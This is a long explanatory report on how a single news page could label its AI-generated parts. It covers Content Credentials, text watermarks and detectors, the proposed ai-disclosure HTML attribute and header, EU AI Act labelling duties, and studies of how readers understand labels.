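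The third danger is that a trusted device or key produces records it shouldn't. In August 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera with a software update. Within weeks a photographer showed that a flaw in one shooting mode let the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued.

Nikon's response was probably the only safe one, but it also hurt photographers who had done nothing wrong, because a signature from an affected camera could no longer distinguish a real picture from a false one. Revocation also leaves the status of older files unsettled, because validity depends on when a file was signed. A record with an independent timestamp from before the revocation may still pass, whether or not the picture is genuine.

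The effects of a similar failure in text would depend on whose key it was. If the newspaper holds its own key inside its publishing system, an intruder could sign a false story in the newspaper's name, and the newspaper would have to revoke its certificate and sign its genuine articles again. If the company that makes the publishing system signs for all its customers, one intrusion would affect them all. Readers of the pool story would then see a warning on the reporter's work because of a security fault at a company they may not know.

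### When the text has no record

Most text on the web has no manifest, and a missing one proves little. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, explaining that the records are optional and that it does not want to create a lower class of unsigned media. It also acknowledges that anyone can remove a record.

One remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest elsewhere and use the content to find it. C2PA's guidance describes online stores for this purpose, which are also useful for formats that can't hold a manifest. To look up a story, a program needs a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the text does, unlike a hash.

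writerslogic's *c2pa text binding* includes one such fingerprint. It reduces a document to 256 bits, based on the sequence of sentence lengths, the shape of the paragraphs, the punctuation, and the pattern of small words such as "the" and "of". Two documents count as a match if their fingerprints differ in no more than 24 bits. Two random fingerprints would differ in about 128, which leaves a wide margin. Replacing words with synonyms changes the fingerprint very little, so a lightly reworded copy of the pool story could still lead to the newspaper's manifest. A teaser of one sentence has almost no structure to measure, however, and would be much easier to confuse with another. A match also leads only to a record that somebody once made. If the newspaper never signed the summary, there is nothing to find.

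#### Watermarks in the choice of words

Google watermarks text from its Gemini models with a system called SynthID. In a common, simple watermark design, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves before the model chooses each word. The model then picks more often from one half, the favoured one, without readers noticing. A detector with the key counts how many words came from the favoured halves. Ordinary human writing should score about 50%.

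If *T* is the number of words and *g* the number from the favoured halves, the detector can calculate how far the text is from chance:

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) ÷ (√*T*/2)

If the model chooses favoured words 65% of the time, a 200-word summary would have about 130 of them instead of 100, which gives a *z* of 4.2. Unmarked text would reach that score less than once in 50,000 tries. A 20-word teaser would have 13 instead of 10, a *z* of 1.3, and about one unmarked teaser in eight would score at least that high, so the shortest parts of a composite page are the hardest to test.

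Mixing human and machine text weakens the signal further. Suppose a page has a 60-word AI summary and 540 words by the reporter. The summary alone has a *z* of 2.3, but a detector that reads the whole page finds about 309 favoured words in 600 and gets 0.7, which is indistinguishable from chance. The detector could test one stretch of the page at a time, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Editing also weakens the signal. If an editor rewrites a third of the 200-word summary, the score falls from 4.2 to about 2.8, and it falls further in designs where the favoured words depend on the preceding word.

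The newspaper's software might send one summary to Google's model and the next to another company's, as the WordPress component can. Anyone checking the page would need a detector from each company, and some companies may not watermark their text at all.

#### Detectors that judge by style

Other detectors work without help from the model's maker. They learn from many examples how human and machine writing differ, then estimate which kind a new text is. Pangram, the detector used in the survey of American newspapers, is one of these. At its reported false alarm rate, it would have wrongly flagged fewer than about 190 articles in that survey, or roughly 1% of everything it flagged. That is accurate enough to estimate how common AI text is across an industry, but an editor would need more evidence to accuse a single reporter.

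Mixed text is harder to classify. EditLens, a model presented in 2025 by researchers working with Pangram, estimates how much AI has edited a text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases that the detector finds, was 94.7% with two categories and 90.4% with three (human, machine-made and mixed). These scores are for whole texts, so they don't show how well a detector can find the one sentence in the pool story that a model rewrote. A single sentence gives the detector much less text to analyze.

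## The ai-disclosure attribute: labelling one element of a page at a time

A signature on a news story fails as soon as an editor corrects a word. In January 2026 David Weekly, a technologist who once represented the bank Capital One at W3C, proposed a simpler mark that a correction can't break. The newspaper would add a short, unsigned declaration of how much AI was involved to the code beside each part of the page.

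An HTML page is made of elements, such as headings, paragraphs and boxes. Each element starts with a tag in angle brackets, and an attribute is a setting inside that tag. Web developers already write `lang="fr"` in a paragraph's tag to mark its text as French. Under Weekly's proposal, they could write `ai-disclosure="ai-generated"` in the same place.

### Marking a page, a reply or an element

Weekly wanted a way to label single elements because the existing proposals covered too much at once. Issue 9479, in the public tracker of WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard, is a request for a tag that describes the whole page. Weekly says in Search Engine Journal's *Why Proposal To Label Sections Of AI Generated Content Is Controvesial* that at least 42 commenters on the issue saw the lack of a way to mark individual sections as the main gap.

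The other proposal concerns HTTP, the rules by which a browser requests a file and a server replies. Each reply begins with headers, which are lines of data that readers don't see. In *AI Content Disclosure Header*, Abaris (2026) proposed a new header, AI-Disclosure, that can give the degree of AI involvement, the model, its provider, the person or team who reviewed the content, and the date.

The header applies to everything in the reply, and Abaris refers anyone who needs more detail to C2PA. On the swimming pool page, the server sends the reporter's article and the AI summary in one HTML file, so both would get the same value. The photo arrives in a separate reply, so it could have a different value. But the header also works for files that contain no HTML, such as PDFs, and a search engine's crawler can read it without processing the page.

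Weekly also kept a meta tag in the page's head that marks the whole page. It accepts the same four values as the attribute and a fifth, "mixed", for pages whose sections differ. "Mixed" is about as informative as the notice "AI was used on this page", but a program that finds it can then look for marks on the individual elements.

### What the four values mean

Weekly described his values as aligned with those in the header, and they do pair up:

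| Attribute | Weekly's meaning | Header | Abaris's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | No AI involvement | none | AI had no part in creating the content or substantively changing it |
| ai-assisted | A person wrote it and AI edited or refined it | ai-modified | People created most of it and AI helped or changed it |
| ai-generated | AI generated it with human prompting, review or both | ai-originated | AI generated the core, then people reviewed, edited or significantly guided it |
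| autonomous | AI generated it without human oversight | machine-generated | AI generated most or all of it, with little or no human intervention or review |

The paired values don't match for summaries, the kind of text that news sites most often need to mark. Abaris lists summaries of human-written text under "ai-modified", along with grammar checks and style suggestions. But when Weekly first presented his proposal in public, in March 2026, he agreed that an automatically generated summary would be "autonomous", according to the minutes of W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026). The newspaper could therefore label the same summary with the second-mildest value in its header and the strongest in its HTML.

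The value "ai-generated" can arguably cover both reviewed and unreviewed text. If a staff member selects fifty old stories in WordPress and generates summaries for all of them at once, the value arguably fits because a person prompted the AI, even though nobody read the results. An editor who corrected every summary by hand would use the same value. The W3C group that took up the proposal describes this level as "AI-authored but human reviewed", which is clearer because readers mostly want to know whether anybody checked the text.

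Two optional attributes, `ai-model` and `ai-provider`, name the model and the company that made it. Neither records the editor who approved the summary or the organisation that will correct it, although the header does have a field for the reviewer.

### The swimming pool page in code

The newspaper could mark its page like this, with the addresses and the model's name left as placeholders:

```html
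<head>
  <meta name="ai-disclosure" content="mixed">
</head>
<body>
  <article ai-disclosure="none">
    <h1>Council votes to close swimming pool for a year</h1>
    <div ai-disclosure="autonomous" ai-model="MODEL" ai-provider="AI COMPANY">
      <h2>AI summary</h2>
      <p>The pool will close for one year of repairs.</p>
    </div>
    <p>The town council voted on Tuesday to close the pool.</p>
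  </article>

  <div id="sponsored-links"></div>
  <script src="WIDGET SUPPLIER'S ADDRESS"></script>

  <iframe ai-disclosure="autonomous" title="Ask our chatbot"
          src="CHATBOT SUPPLIER'S ADDRESS"></iframe>
</body>
```

The `meta` line labels the page as containing parts with different levels of AI involvement. The `article` tag opens the news story and marks it as made without AI. The headline in `h1` and the reporter's paragraph have no labels of their own, so they inherit the article's value.

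HTML already handles languages this way. A paragraph inside an English article counts as English unless its own tag has a different `lang` value. By the same rule, the `div`, a plain box around the summary, overrides "none" for that text. Its tag also names the model and the AI company. After the box closes, "none" applies again, so the reporter's paragraph counts as human work.

The `h2` line prints the words "AI summary" on the screen. The newspaper needs this visible label because a browser doesn't display the attribute.

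The empty `div` called "sponsored-links" reserves a space, and the `script` line loads the supplier's code, which fills that space with teasers. Neither has an `ai-disclosure` value. The `iframe` shows the chatbot, which is another company's web page, inside the newspaper's own page, and the newspaper has marked the whole `iframe` "autonomous".

Inheritance saves work, but it can mislabel content. Many news sites insert sponsored links between the paragraphs of a story. If those links were inside an `article` marked "none", they would inherit the mark, and an advertiser's AI-written teaser would be labelled as human work. Headlines have the same problem. WordPress's plugin can draft titles, and a title written by a model would inherit "none" unless somebody marked it separately. A cautious publisher would put "none" only on the reporter's paragraphs.

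### What the newspaper can truthfully declare

The newspaper can mark the summary with confidence because its own system made it and its managers know whether anyone reads summaries before publication. The publishing system should copy the model's name from each result, because WordPress's software may switch models and a name typed into the page's template would sometimes be wrong.

The article is harder to label, because "none" is a claim about how the reporter worked, which the editor can't see. Quotations may need their own labels. If a source sends in AI-written text, as probably happened at the Calexico Chronicle, a publisher who knows about it can put the quotation in its own element and label it.

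Only the supplier or the advertiser knows how each teaser was made. The newspaper can't simply mark the box "mixed", because Weekly offers that value only for the page-level tag. Its best choice is to leave the box unmarked and require the supplier to mark each teaser. The newspaper can truthfully mark the chatbot window "autonomous", because nobody reviews the answers before a reader sees them. Only the chatbot's supplier can be sure which model produced each answer.

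Safari shows the summaries that readers request in its own interface, outside the page's code, so no attribute in the newspaper's HTML can cover them. But at The Standard in London, a script on the page inserts the summary that Chrome's model writes, so the site could label it "autonomous". It would have to leave out `ai-model` or look up the model for each reader, since the model varies between browsers.

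The attribute also can't label some text inside the page's code. Screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind people, describe a photo using its alt text, which is itself an attribute of the image. Janina Sajka told the March meeting that she was seeing a lot of alt text written by AI on the fly, and that mistakes matter especially in teaching material. Weekly suggested marking the visible caption "autonomous", but the minute-taker pointed out that this wouldn't work for alt text, because one attribute can't be attached to another. If the newspaper marked the pool photo "none", a blind reader couldn't tell whether that covered only the picture or the description too.

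### Embedded code can change the mark

The widget's script can rewrite any `ai-disclosure` value on the newspaper's page. A browser gives a script that a page loads directly the same power over that page as the newspaper's own code. One instruction would be enough to relabel the reporter's article:

```js
document.querySelector("article").setAttribute("ai-disclosure", "autonomous");
```

A supplier has little reason to do that, and more reason to mark its own teasers "none" or delete a mark that reduces clicks. The newspaper can choose which suppliers' scripts to load, but it can't easily keep a loaded script from changing other parts of the page.

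An `iframe` from another company's address does confine the chatbot. Browsers stop the page inside the `iframe` from reading or changing the page around it, so the chatbot can mark its own answers but can't mark or change the article. The newspaper's code can't read the marks on the answers either. A program would have to inspect both documents to give a complete account of the page.

Nothing checks any of these values. Weekly contrasted his voluntary declaration with C2PA's cryptographic verification but meant the two to work together. Abaris warns that computers relaying a reply to the reader can "trivially" fake or alter the header unless the connection is secure, and forbids browsers to rely on it for security decisions.

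The attribute also doesn't record who set it. If Taboola's code marked a teaser "none", the finished page would look the same as if the newspaper had done so. A reader who learned that a model wrote the teaser would naturally blame the newspaper for Taboola's false label. `ai-provider` doesn't help, because it names the AI company. Another attribute naming whoever made the declaration would at least give readers a starting point for finding out who was responsible, though a script could falsify that too.

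At the March meeting, Alex Dawson asked about marking third-party content. Weekly asked whether he meant the target of a link, and Dawson said he meant imported content. Weekly's reply was still about links, where a mark might no longer match the linked page. The minutes record no answer for imported content such as widgets.

### Honest sites and silent ones

A newspaper that labels its AI-written summary with the ai-disclosure attribute does extra work and takes the risk of telling every search engine that a machine wrote it. A site that runs the same story through a model and publishes the result can leave the attribute out and look no different from a site whose owners have never heard of it.

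Fabien Gandon, who chairs the interest group, asked in January what publishers would gain from the attribute beyond compliance with EU rules. Weekly (2026) found the benefits more obvious for readers and for companies that collect text to train AI. In March, Weekly listed trust, legal compliance and perhaps a better position in search results as benefits for publishers. Gandon agreed that search mattered. He said that PICS, an older W3C system for rating the content of pages, had spread further than P3P, a W3C system for describing privacy practices, because of such incentives.

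A boost in search rankings would be a powerful incentive to use the attribute, but it would also reward lying. If pages marked "none" ranked higher, content farms would mark everything "none". The search engine would then have to check, probably with a style detector, and detectors are weakest on the short, mixed passages that the attribute was designed to distinguish. Occasional checks might be enough if a site lost its ranking everywhere after one false mark.

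A commenter quoted by Search Engine Journal saw the attribute mainly as a way to satisfy regulators, with no clear benefit for the web. That is a fair description of why many sites would use it, but it would also help a newspaper that wants software to distinguish its reporting from its AI-generated summaries.

The value "none" is the easiest to misuse. One participant in the W3C meeting thought `ai-disclosure="none"` looked odd, as if the site were making no disclosure. A bigger danger is that a publisher puts "none" in the template for all its articles and forgets about it. The claim that no AI was used then becomes unintentionally false the first time a reporter pastes in a chatbot's paragraph.

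Weekly asked what should happen to a site that lies, but had no settled answer. Dawson noted that the EU regulates environmental claims, so a false statement about AI use could have consequences where AI has the larger environmental impact. For sites that aren't sure, leaving the attribute out is safer than guessing. The header draft states that a missing header implies nothing about AI use, and it makes sense to read a missing attribute the same way.

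### Screen readers and the aside element

Weekly's example puts an AI summary in an `aside`, an element for material only indirectly related to the main content, such as a list of other stories. Search Engine Journal objected that a summary is the main content in shorter form. Someone using a screen reader might reasonably skip an `aside` and miss the summary. Search Engine Journal also objected to his use of `section`, which groups content by theme, to mark authorship.

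The first objection is sound, but it applies only to the example, since the attribute works on any element. The pool page avoids the problem by using a `div`, which has no meaning of its own. The second objection is weaker. Weekly's `section` contains an investigation of a city budget under its own heading, so it is an ordinary thematic group with an extra attribute.

Even on the right element, the attribute doesn't tell a blind reader that AI wrote the text, because screen readers don't support it yet. Like a sighted reader, a blind reader has to rely on the words "AI summary" in the heading.

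### Are four values enough?

Max Gendler, a chair of the interest group, was worried about the line between "ai-assisted" and "ai-generated". For example, if the reporter types rough bullet-point notes from the council meeting and a model turns them into an article, the model writes every sentence using only facts the reporter supplied. Weekly asked whether the test should be who wrote the first draft, and conceded that this was probably the fuzziest part of his proposal. Gendler asked for a document of worked examples, which would help publishers more than a fifth value would.

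Pierre-Antoine Champin asked about material from a database or a sensor, such as the pool's water temperature. Weekly thought it would count as "autonomous" because nobody reviews it before publication. Another participant objected that the label would then no longer be an AI disclosure. The objection is right, because a reader who saw "autonomous" beside a thermometer reading would think a model had made it up.

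At the other end of the scale, grammar checking is hard to classify. Abaris lists AI grammar checking under "ai-modified", yet defines "none" as the absence of substantive modification, so an article with corrected commas seems to fit both. Weekly expects that within a few years all web content will be made with at least some help from AI. If he is right, honest publishers will have to stop using "none", and "ai-assisted" will cover everything from a corrected comma to a rewritten page.

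Drupal, a publishing system like WordPress, has chosen finer grades. *AI Disclosure*, the documentation of a Drupal add-on, lists nine, from "human_only" to "ai_deepfake". Drupal's plan for the add-on has separate grades for translation and summaries. AI tools can report their own involvement for an editor to accept or dismiss, which would prevent some accidental uses of "none".

But Drupal records one disclosure for each piece of content in each language, so the pool story and the summary stored with it would get the same grade. The add-on gives more detail than Weekly's attribute about how AI was involved, but less about which parts of the page it was used for. The plan leaves chatbot notices out of the first version.

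### Where the proposal stands

Weekly proposed a W3C community group on 2 February 2026, and five people, including him, supported its creation. He chairs it with Doğu Abaris, who wrote the header draft. Anyone can propose such a group, and W3C says that hosting one doesn't mean endorsing its work.

The group held its first call on 11 May to discuss scope, use cases and the choice of mechanism, and scheduled another for 8 June. W3C's mail archives contain only 15 messages from the group's public mailing list from February to July. W3C (2026) then announced a meeting on 5 October to vote on ratifying the group's final draft report. Ratification would make it the agreed report of a community group, still several steps short of a web standard.

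Abaris's *AI-Disclosure Header* (2026), the January draft of the header, was due to expire on 3 August. Internet drafts routinely lapse after six months unless the author submits a new version.

Browser makers have more influence over the attribute's future than the group does. In January Weekly listed it on ChromeStatus, Google's public record of possible Chrome features, and asked Mozilla and WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, for their positions. Tech Edition's *Google explores a new way for Chrome to label AI-generated content* cautioned that the listing showed interest but not a commitment, that many listed features never reach users, and that Google had given no timeline.

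Some publishers may not wait for the attribute. In *Metadata for AI Generated Outputs*, Eden called the proposal "rather well thought through", but he is wary of new special-purpose attributes and saw little public progress. He looked at existing options, such as HTML's `samp` element, which marks the output of a computer program, and schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing pages to software. One of his readers already uses schema.org to attach IPTC's source type codes to blog posts, alongside a visible "Written with AI" tag.

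The newspaper could also add `ai-disclosure` to its page now, because browsers ignore attributes they don't recognise, though a code checker would flag the unofficial name. It could then add a rule to its style sheet that prints "Written by AI, not reviewed" above every element marked "autonomous", so that the visible label always matched the declaration in the code.

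## The European Union's labelling rules applied to one news page

Content Credentials and the ai-disclosure attribute are voluntary, but a newspaper with readers in the European Union must visibly label some of its AI text. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required this since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include a case very similar to the swimming pool story. They list an AI summary of a human-written newspaper article about a town council's decision as an example of text that needs a label. The other parts of the page fall under different rules, and some need no label.

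### Providers and deployers

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in its professional work. A publisher that builds a summary tool for its own newsroom is both a provider and a deployer.

Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine. They must also mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, so that software can detect that they are AI-made. Deployers must visibly label deep fakes (realistic AI-made pictures, sound or video that would falsely appear authentic) and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Readers must be able to notice the label without special tools by the time they first see the content. Marking the summary "autonomous" in the page's HTML would therefore not be enough.

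A newspaper outside the EU has the same duties if it expects people in the EU to read its AI text. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A local paper with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000. Any reader can complain to the national authority.

Companies whose generative systems were already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the hidden marks. The questions and answers on the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page mention this extension without limiting it to hidden marks, so a newspaper might have thought its old summary tool was exempt from labels until December, but the guidelines rule that out. The guidelines exempt text published before 2 August, but for a summary this depends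 on the date of the summary, not the story. If staff use WordPress to generate summaries for fifty old stories today, the summaries need labels even though the stories don't.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Much of the practical detail comes from the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) wrote for the European Commission as independent experts. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to prove that their own methods are adequate.

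### The reporter's article and its photo

The article needs no label, because it was made without AI. If the reporter had asked a model to fix the grammar, the tool's provider would not even have had to add a hidden mark, since the European Commission treats corrections and light polishing as standard editing. If the reporter had used a model to write whole paragraphs, any duty to label them would fall on the newspaper, because employees and freelancers working under its direction are not separate deployers.

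If a source wrote a quotation with AI, the newspaper had no authority over that use, so it is probably not a deployer and has no duty to label the quotation.

The photo falls under the rule on deep fakes. The Commission gives removing a passer-by from the background as an example of a minor edit, but warns that heavy AI editing of the background in a journalistic picture may mislead. The picture editor's removal of the tree could count as either minor or misleading. It hardly matters in a story about repair costs, but if the council had promised to protect the trees around the pool, it would change what readers believe.

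The designer's drawing of the renovated pool would need a label if it were photorealistic and readers could take it for a photograph, but not if it were a cartoon. A deep fake can show something that doesn't exist yet, as long as it plausibly could. An editor's approval would not remove the need for a label, because the exemption for reviewed content covers only text.

### The AI summary and the editor's sign-off

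The newspaper must label the summary because its publishing system produced it after the editor had gone home. It would not need a label if a person had reviewed the text or an editor had exercised control over it, and if a person or company held editorial responsibility, which the European Commission defines as ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The company that publishes a newspaper normally holds that responsibility already, so the need for a label depends on whether there was human review or editorial control.

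The Commission counts a review only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. A spell-check doesn't count, nor does a check by another AI system, a quick approval, or an editorial policy that nobody applied to the text. At Terra, where a journalist can edit each summary before publication, the exemption applies if the journalist checks the summary to this standard. Bloomberg says its journalists control whether a summary appears, but the exemption would not cover any summary that went out unread.

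The exemption also lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. Suppose the editor checks the pool summary at six o'clock. At nine the reporter adds a paragraph about swimming lessons, and the publishing system writes a new summary. The new version needs a label until somebody checks it. The newspaper's software has to switch the label back on whenever the model runs again, and a setting the editor chooses once per story won't do this.

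It is less clear how much of the page the label should cover. The Commission says text that AI modifies or supplements after sign-off counts as AI-generated or manipulated, and a strict reader could apply this to both the article and the added summary. Bontcheva and colleagues allow a deployer to label only the part that AI wrote or changed. The newspaper could also print one AI icon beside the headline, but readers would then reasonably think a model had written the reporter's story.

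Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an editor read a particular summary. The Code requires signatories without established editorial procedures to have a written policy and to identify who is responsible, but not to document each review. Media companies can rely on the procedures they already have.

#### The hidden mark on a short summary

The guidelines list AI summaries among the outputs that need a hidden mark, but it is unclear who has to add it on the pool page. WordPress's plugin contains no model, and the Commission exempts open-source components that are not themselves AI systems. Article 50 doesn't directly cover models either. If the newspaper uses an AI company's service as sold, that company is probably the provider. If the plugin and the model together count as a new system, the newspaper could be the provider.

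The mark may also be missing because the text is too short. Under the Code, AI companies need not watermark text of fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 150 English words, and many news summaries are shorter than that. Signed metadata could mark these shorter texts, but according to the Code, free-form text can't carry any. The Code gives text shown on a website as an example of free-form text, and text inside an HTML file as an example of text in a container, which can carry metadata. The pool summary fits both descriptions, so an AI company that treated it as free-form text could supply a 60-word summary with no hidden mark.

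### The supplier's widget

Who counts as the deployer of AI in the sponsored links depends on who decided to use it. In the European Commission's reading, a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, but doesn't need technical control over it. If a company that sells pool covers writes its teaser with Taboola's tool, that company is the deployer and Taboola is the provider. If Taboola's software rewrites teasers without the advertiser choosing this, Taboola is probably both provider and deployer. If an advertiser hires an agency and lets it choose the tools, the agency is the deployer and the advertiser is not.

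The newspaper is probably not the deployer in any of these cases. The Commission excludes companies, such as hosting services and broadcasters, that only pass on AI content made by others, and a newspaper that rents out the space below an article is in much the same position. The Commission encourages these companies to keep existing labels and inform their audiences, and says that labelling someone else's content doesn't make a company a deployer. A newspaper can therefore label the teasers without taking on the advertiser's legal duties.

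If the newspaper instead pays a supplier for a widget that summarises the newspaper's stories, the newspaper has decided what the AI is for and where the text appears. The newspaper would then be the deployer, even though the supplier runs the software, and would have to label the summaries or have somebody check them. The guidelines have no example of a widget, so a court could decide differently.

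Nobody has to label most teasers. The Commission exempts advertising text from the rule unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. "Pool owners are switching to this cover" is exempt, but "This cover prevents drowning" might not be. A picture can need a label even when the words don't, for example if AI makes the cover look sturdier than it is. A teaser's text is also far too short for the Code to require a watermark, so readers may have no sign that a model wrote it.

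### The chatbot

The chatbot's supplier, as its provider, must make sure readers know they are dealing with AI. If the newspaper builds the chatbot itself, the duty falls on the newspaper. The same may be true if the newspaper commissions a chatbot from a supplier and launches it under its own name, because the Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a system developed for it.

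The European Commission accepts a message such as "You are interacting with an AI system" at the start of the conversation, and a single notice is usually enough. It rejects "Services on this website use AI" as too general, so the newspaper's footer is not enough either. It also rejects the word "assistant" on its own and a line in the terms and conditions. But the notice doesn't have to identify the supplier, so a reader who gets a wrong answer about the pool will know that an AI system gave it but not who supplied the system.

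The Commission's guidelines also require AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as making bookings or purchases) to disclose on whose behalf they are acting, so that people know who is accountable. If the newspaper's chatbot could book a swimming lesson, it would have to disclose whether it was acting for the reader, the newspaper or the swimming school. The guidelines don't extend this requirement to chatbots that only answer questions about the news, although the same reasoning would apply, since somebody has to correct their mistakes too.

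The rule on public-interest text doesn't cover the chatbot's answers, because they aren't published. The Commission gives the example of a news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. If the chatbot wrongly tells a reader that the pool is closing permanently, the answer needs no label of its own and no editor has to check it. Text is published when a fairly large and open-ended group can see it, at the same time or one after another. A supplier that stores popular answers and shows them to later readers may therefore be publishing them. Liability for a wrong answer is a separate question for the courts.

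### The browser's summary

Only the reader who presses Safari's button sees the summary, so it probably needs no label either. The reader is not a deployer, because the definition leaves out purely personal use. Apple, as the provider, still has to mark the text in a way that software can detect.

On The Standard's site, the page's code requests the summary from Chrome's model. The newspaper is probably the deployer because it decided to use AI there, but each summary appears on only one reader's screen. By analogy with the chatbot, the newspaper may not have to label the summary, even though it would have to label the same text if its own server had generated it. The analogy is weaker if the page generates a summary automatically for every visitor, because in the European Commission's example the user prompted the chatbot.

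| Part | Who has the duty | What the reader must see | Hidden mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Nobody, if no AI was involved | Nothing | None |
| Summary above the article | The newspaper, for the label | A label, unless somebody reviewed the text | The tool's provider must add one, but the Code asks for no watermark on short text |
| Teaser | Usually the advertiser, if a label is needed | Usually nothing | As for the summary |
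| Chatbot's answer | The supplier, or the newspaper if the chatbot is its own | A notice that the chatbot is AI | The provider must add one, with the same gap for short text |
| Browser's summary | The browser company, for the mark | Probably nothing | As for the chatbot |

### Three icons

The EU offers publishers free icons that show the letters "AI" alone, with the word "generated", or with the word "modified". The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* recommends "generated" for content that AI made entirely, without human elements or editorial control apart from prompting, and lists news summaries as an example. "Modified" is for human work that AI partly changed. Publishers can combine the icon without an extra word with their own wording. The icons are optional, and using one doesn't prove that a publisher has complied with the labelling rules.

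Bontcheva and colleagues reported that, in user tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icons better when the icons included a word such as "modified". The tests also covered trust and whether content seemed authentic, but the subjects listed did not include whom readers would blame for a mistake.

If the newspaper puts the "generated" icon above its pool summary, readers learn that a model wrote the summary, but not whose model it was or whether the newspaper or a supplier runs the tool. The icon also doesn't show that the facts came from the reporter's article, so readers may blame the model for the reporter's mistake.

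The "modified" icon doesn't identify the changed passage. Suppose a model adds two sentences about other pools to the reporter's article after sign-off, and the newspaper puts the icon beside the headline. Readers can't tell those two sentences from the reporter's work. The Code encourages publishers to add a second layer, perhaps opened by a click, that explains what AI changed, and a task force will consider connecting it to provenance data. A C2PA region of interest could supply the location of the change. For now the extra layer is optional, as is a feature that would let detection tools show which part of a text or picture AI altered.

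### Whose name goes in the hidden mark

The EU doesn't require the hidden mark to name anybody. Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage AI companies to include the company's name, the system's name and the time. The European Commission explains that marks concern how content was made, not who made it, and that AI companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. That is a good reason to leave out the name of a reporter or a confidential source, but not the name of an AI company, which has no privacy to protect.

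Unlike the EU, China and California require AI providers to identify themselves in the content they generate. China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, require AI services to put their name or a code for it in each file's metadata, along with a number for the content. A platform that distributes the file has to add its own name or code, so the record can identify both the maker and the distributor. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large AI providers to include their name, the name and version of the system, the time, and a unique identifier. It applies to images, video and audio but not to text. A 2025 amendment moved its starting date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50.

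A mark on the retouched pool photo that met only the EU's minimum would show that AI had changed the picture. A mark that followed California's rules would also name the company behind the tool. California's law doesn't cover the summary, because it is text. China's rules cover text, but they put the company's name in a file's metadata, and a summary inserted into a web page has no file of its own. None of these rules requires the AI company's mark to name the newspaper, although the newspaper chose the tool and published the result.

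### The argument over reviewed text

The editorial exemption lets a newspaper publish an unlabelled article drafted entirely by a model, as long as an editor has checked it properly. The main argument for the exemption is that somebody is already responsible for the text. The European Commission expects the responsible person or company to publish its identity and contact details where readers can easily find them, so a reader who spots a mistake can demand a correction without knowing which tool made it. The exemption also gives newspapers a reason to check their AI text, which they would lose if they had to label it whether or not they checked it.

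Critics can reply that knowing whom to complain to doesn't tell a reader where the text came from, and that text written by AI still comes from AI after an editor checks it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made a broad case for labels in eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*, saying that "Europeans have a right to know whether what they see, hear or read" comes from AI.

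The Code has a similar difficulty. Bontcheva and colleagues describe the label as information about a text's artificial origin, not about how far to trust it. A human check affects trust but doesn't change the origin, so on this account it should not remove the label. The exemption for checked text makes more sense if the label is a warning that nobody has checked it. Readers have no way of knowing about this exemption, and some will assume that an unlabelled article was written entirely by people.

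Treating pictures differently from text is easier to defend. Readers take a photograph as evidence that something happened in front of a camera, and an editor's approval can't make that true of a generated image. But an editor can check a written claim about the pool, whoever drafted it.

The exemption also leaves the hidden mark in place, because the AI company's duty doesn't depend on what the newspaper's editors do. A longer article that a model drafted and an editor approved could reach readers with a watermark but no label. For now, the Code lets companies limit text detectors to verified experts, including journalists and fact-checkers. If one of them found the watermark, the newspaper could truthfully say it had followed the law, but its readers might still feel misled. The newspaper could avoid this by printing "A model drafted this article and our news desk checked it", which Article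 50 allows but doesn't require.

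## Whether readers understand labels that separate human from machine work

A line such as "A model drafted this article and our news desk checked it" helps only if readers understand it as the newspaper intended. One reader may picture an editor calling the council to confirm the dates, and another may picture someone skimming for typos. Researchers have started to test such labels by showing them to people and asking who they think did what.

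### Four ways to show who did what

Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, compared four ways of showing how a journalist and a model had shared the work on a news article. They collected 69 ideas, including stamps, bar charts, sliders and pop-ups, from ten designers and design researchers, and built four of the ideas as working prototypes.

The text notice was a short passage that named the AI model and described what it and the journalist had each done. The role timeline was a row of person and robot icons in the order they had worked, with a line of explanation under each. The task timeline showed five stages in the making of an article, marked AI involvement with a sparkle symbol, and gave details when the reader hovered over a stage. The chatbot was a menu of fixed questions about the model and the division of work.

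The labels described two BBC stories on low-stakes subjects, each in two versions. For the mostly human version, the researchers gave ChatGPT the original article and asked it to write a headline and make small style changes. For the mostly AI version, they gave it only the headline and asked for 400 words.

In May and June 2025, 32 people aged 22 to 72 each saw all sixteen combinations of article and label. They read the article, the label appeared beneath it, and they then answered questions about how much of the work was human, which tasks the AI had done and how clear the label was. An eye tracker recorded where they looked and produced usable data for 20 of them.

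Most people could tell the mostly human articles from the mostly AI ones with any of the four labels, though some thought humans and AI had contributed equally. People's answers also shifted in different directions depending on the label's design.

| Design | How readers rated it | How it shifted their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Text notice | Weakest at showing the steps of the work | No shift that stood out |
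| Role timeline | Clearer than the text notice and the chatbot | Mostly human articles seemed more machine-made |
| Task timeline | Good at showing steps, and most often ranked first | Mostly AI articles seemed more human |
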